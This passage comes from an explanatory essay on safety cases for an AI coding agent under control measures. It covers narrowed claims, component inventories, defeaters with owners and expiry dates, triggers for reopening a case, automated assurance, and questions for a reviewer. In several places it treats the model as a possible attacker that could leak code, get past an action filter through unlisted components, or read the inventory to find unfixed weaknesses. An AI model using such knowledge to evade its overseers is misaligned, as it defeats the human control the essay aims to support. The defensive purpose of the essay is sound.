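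The coding agent's team uses all four responses. It spends two more weeks searching, blocks unlisted programs and connections, restricts the agent's account and offers the agent to only one group of engineers. This group builds internal tools and has three projects, none of which supplies code to a customer service.

| | Top claim |
|---|---|
| Before | When engineers use the agent on internal code, it will not send that code outside the company or damage the services its customers rely on, even if the model tries to. |
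| After | Until January 31, 2027, when the internal-tools group uses the tested version of the agent on its three projects, the agent will not send code from any other project outside the company or damage the services its customers rely on, even if the model tries to. |

The new claim does not cover leaks of code from the three projects. The team still tries to prevent them, but can no longer promise that no route for them exists. Whoever approves the safety case has to accept this risk explicitly, after considering what a competitor or an attacker could do with the code.

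The new claim also depends on an inventory, but a much shorter one. The team has to know every key that the agent could obtain and everything that each key opens. It can test this by trying the keys on other projects and on customer services. In the earlier calculation, 99% confidence in the listed components and 80% confidence in the list gave 79.2% overall. If the team is 97% confident in the shorter list, the same calculation gives about 96%, and most of that gain comes from making a narrower claim.

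### Recording what the team does not know

The Nimrod's safety case did record its unknowns, as open hazards. But many of them came with only a vague recommendation for further work, and the approvers did not know how many there were. A useful record turns each doubt into a defeater with a named owner, the evidence that would remove it and an expiry date. The coding agent's record might begin like this:

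| Defeater | Owner | Evidence that would remove it | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the agent may be running outside the company's network | Head of the platform team | The model supplier's logs for the past 90 days show requests only from listed machines | January 8, 2027 |
| The log reviewer may depend on a model that nobody has listed | Engineer who maintains the log reviewer | The log reviewer works normally with every unlisted connection blocked | January 15, 2027 |
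| The agent may be able to obtain a key to a fourth project | Administrator of the credential store | Every key within the agent's reach fails on every other project | December 18, 2026 |

The owner should be one person with the time and access to investigate. A committee is a poor owner because each member can assume somebody else is doing the work.

The team should write down the required evidence before anyone starts looking for it. Otherwise, a tired owner may settle for whatever turns up, or just change the label, as the ministry's team did when it rated H73 "Tolerable". If the owner later wants to accept weaker evidence, a reviewer should have to agree.

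Permission to proceed despite the doubt lasts only until the expiry date. After that, any use of the agent that relies on the challenged claim has to stop until somebody provides the evidence. The approver can extend the date only by signing a new decision that gives a reason. The number of open defeaters belongs on the first page of the safety case, where the approver will see it.

A list of named doubts cannot include one that nobody has thought of. The team can partly make up for this by adding a general entry, such as "The inventory may omit a component that could bypass the action filter", with the next scheduled search as its evidence. Each search renews this entry but never closes it permanently.

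### Changes that should reopen the case

The Nimrod became dangerous through changes made over about 20 years. Its manufacturer fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969. In about 1979, the manufacturer added an air-conditioning unit, which the duct supplied with hot air throughout the flight. In about 1989, it installed permanent mid-air refuelling equipment, the probable source of the fuel. An engineer who assessed each change separately could easily have missed the danger they created together.

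AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, notes that modifications and changes of use may have invalidated older hazard analyses. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists missing or neglected procedures for managing change among the problems it finds in safety management. For an AI system, five kinds of change should reopen the safety case automatically:

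| Change | Why it matters | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can take a new kind of action | Whether the action filter sees and understands that action |
| New credential, or wider permissions for an old one | Existing components can reach more systems | Whether the limits on harm still hold |
| New supplier | The system gains dependencies that nobody on the team has examined | What the supplier's service needs, and how the team will learn of changes |
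| New model version | The model may get past safeguards that stopped the old one | The tests of each safeguard |
| New network route | A claim that no route exists may now be false | The isolation test, from every affected machine |

Removing a component can matter as much as adding one, as Anthropic found when it removed a workaround that had been hiding another bug. A new use of the system should also reopen the case, even if every component stays the same. If the internal-tools group started using the coding agent on the company's public website code, the inventory would still be correct, but a mistake could now affect customers.

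The team should also reopen the case when it discovers an unlisted component. It has to find out what the component does and why earlier searches missed it, because they may have missed others for the same reason.

When a team reopens a case, it can recheck only the claims that depend on the changed component instead of rewriting the whole case, and keep that component switched off in the meantime. Rechecking might take an afternoon for a new version of the file editor, but it would take much longer for a new model version, because almost every claim in a control case depends on what the model can do.

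These triggers fail when nobody tells the team about a change. A supplier may update a model without notice, and an engineer may not realize that a new key matters. The team can catch some of these changes by running the same small set of tests every day and investigating any unexplained difference in the results.

### Safety cases that update automatically

Some AI systems change too often for people to recheck by hand. Earlier researchers proposed a "living" safety case that evolves with the system. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI-26) offers a way to build one, the Composable Assurance Framework, which makes the safety case part of the automated process that builds, tests and releases an AI system.

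The framework stores each piece of evidence in a machine-readable record about one artefact, such as a dataset or a model. A record has six fields: an identifier for the safety property, a description in words, the method of measurement, the result, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which the result holds. The evidence includes a hash of the artefact. If somebody changes the artefact, its hash no longer matches the recorded one, and the software detects that the old result may not apply.

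Rules then connect the records. Some calculate how a property changes when a developer modifies an artefact. Others combine the properties of several parts. For example, if a system is made of two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, a cautious rule would give the system a score of 0.6. A third kind makes one claim valid only if certain other claims are valid. When an artefact changes, the software follows these connections and rechecks only the claims that depend on it.

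Zhao demonstrated a prototype with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. The chatbot starts with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and a developer adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The framework calculates the new accuracy as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

The average is correct, but it could mislead a reviewer, because a user who asks just about the new documents relies on material that is only 80% accurate.

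After the chatbot's release in the case study, a monitoring service checks a sample of 1,000 answers and finds that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The safety policy requires a rate below 3%, so the software alerts the engineers on duty. It also restores the previous version of the chatbot because the rate is above 4%.

Zhao describes this as a proof of concept and does not claim that one example shows the framework will work everywhere. The example illustrates the rules clearly, but it does not measure how many unsafe releases the framework would stop or how many safe ones it would block. Zhao also says the approach works best with evidence that is certain and easy to quantify. For other questions, such as whether a system is ethically acceptable, Zhao proposes that a human expert sign an approval.

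The automatic update misses changes to an unlisted part because it has no record of that part. Suppose nobody had found the coding agent's settings server, and an engineer changed the rules stored on it. The action filter's own files would stay the same, so their hash would still match and the software would recheck nothing. The safety case would still show that the filter misses 1% of dangerous actions, with today's date beside it, even if the new rules let everything through.

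Monitoring is a partial remedy because it can detect bad results without identifying their cause. If an unlisted component made the chatbot less accurate, the error rate would rise and the software would react. But this works only for harm that somebody chose to measure and that happens often enough to appear in a sample. Monitoring would probably not detect a single leak of the company's code until it was too late.

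Automatic updates would be more useful combined with blocking by default. If the company's machines blocked anything without a current safety record, an unlisted program could not run there unnoticed. A check on the machine itself would have stopped the restart script, which a check only at release would have missed because the script never went through the company's release process.

### Impossible, expensive and dangerous?

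Nobody can make a complete list of a modern AI system's components, so a safety case that depends on one should not win approval. But most claims need only part of the list. Haddon-Cave cites John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at the University of York, who argue that no system is absolutely safe and that the argument in a safety case should therefore be that "the risks are controlled". A team can often make this argument by combining a good but imperfect inventory with limits on harm. If a single missing component could lead to a catastrophe and nothing would limit the damage, the difficulty of making a complete list is a reason to refuse approval.

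The work can also be expensive. The Vectra review that Wilkinson cites reported that some offshore companies doubted whether their safety cases were worth the money, and that in one or two instances the cost might have made it uneconomic to keep operating. The Nimrod's safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, yet it still missed the danger.

A team can save money by starting with the claims that a single missing component would make false. For the coding agent, the keys and network routes deserve far more attention than the text-formatting libraries. The safety case also doesn't need to reproduce every detail. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in west London, thought it should be enough for a safety case to describe the methods used and refer readers to the details.

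Security staff may reasonably worry that a detailed inventory would help attackers, since a list of software versions shows which known flaws to try and a network diagram shows where to go next. The team can keep the full inventory on a restricted system and record the names of keys but not the keys themselves. Outside reviewers can read the inventory on the company's premises, and everyone else can get a summary.

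In a control case, the AI model is one of the possible attackers. The coding agent can read the company's shared code, so the team should not store the inventory or the list of open defeaters there. The model could use them to learn which weaknesses its overseers have not yet fixed.

Too much secrecy can also leave mistakes uncorrected. The Nimrod's full safety case was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, so the crews who could have corrected it had no practical way to read it. Engineers who work with a system every day should be able to see at least the part of the inventory that concerns their work, and have an easy way to report mistakes.

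### Questions for a reviewer

In the evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, a former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recommends asking "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?" The reviewer of an AI safety case can put both to the team, along with these:

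| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| Who has read the whole safety case, apart from its authors? | "Nobody", or "We all saw the slides" |
| Which people who use or maintain the system have corrected the inventory? | "We did not ask them" |
| How did you look for unlisted components, and what did you find? | "We ran one tool, and its list matched ours" |
| Which claims would be false if one component were missing? | "We have not worked that out" |
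| What happens if I start an unlisted program or open an unlisted connection now? | "It would work, and nobody would notice" |
| What is the worst that somebody could do with every key the system can obtain? | "We do not know what all the keys open" |
| Which defeaters are still open, and who owns each one? | Any defeater without an owner, past its expiry date or closed without the agreed evidence |
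| What has changed since the tests? | "Only the model version" |
| What discovery would make you withdraw the safety case? | "We cannot think of one" |
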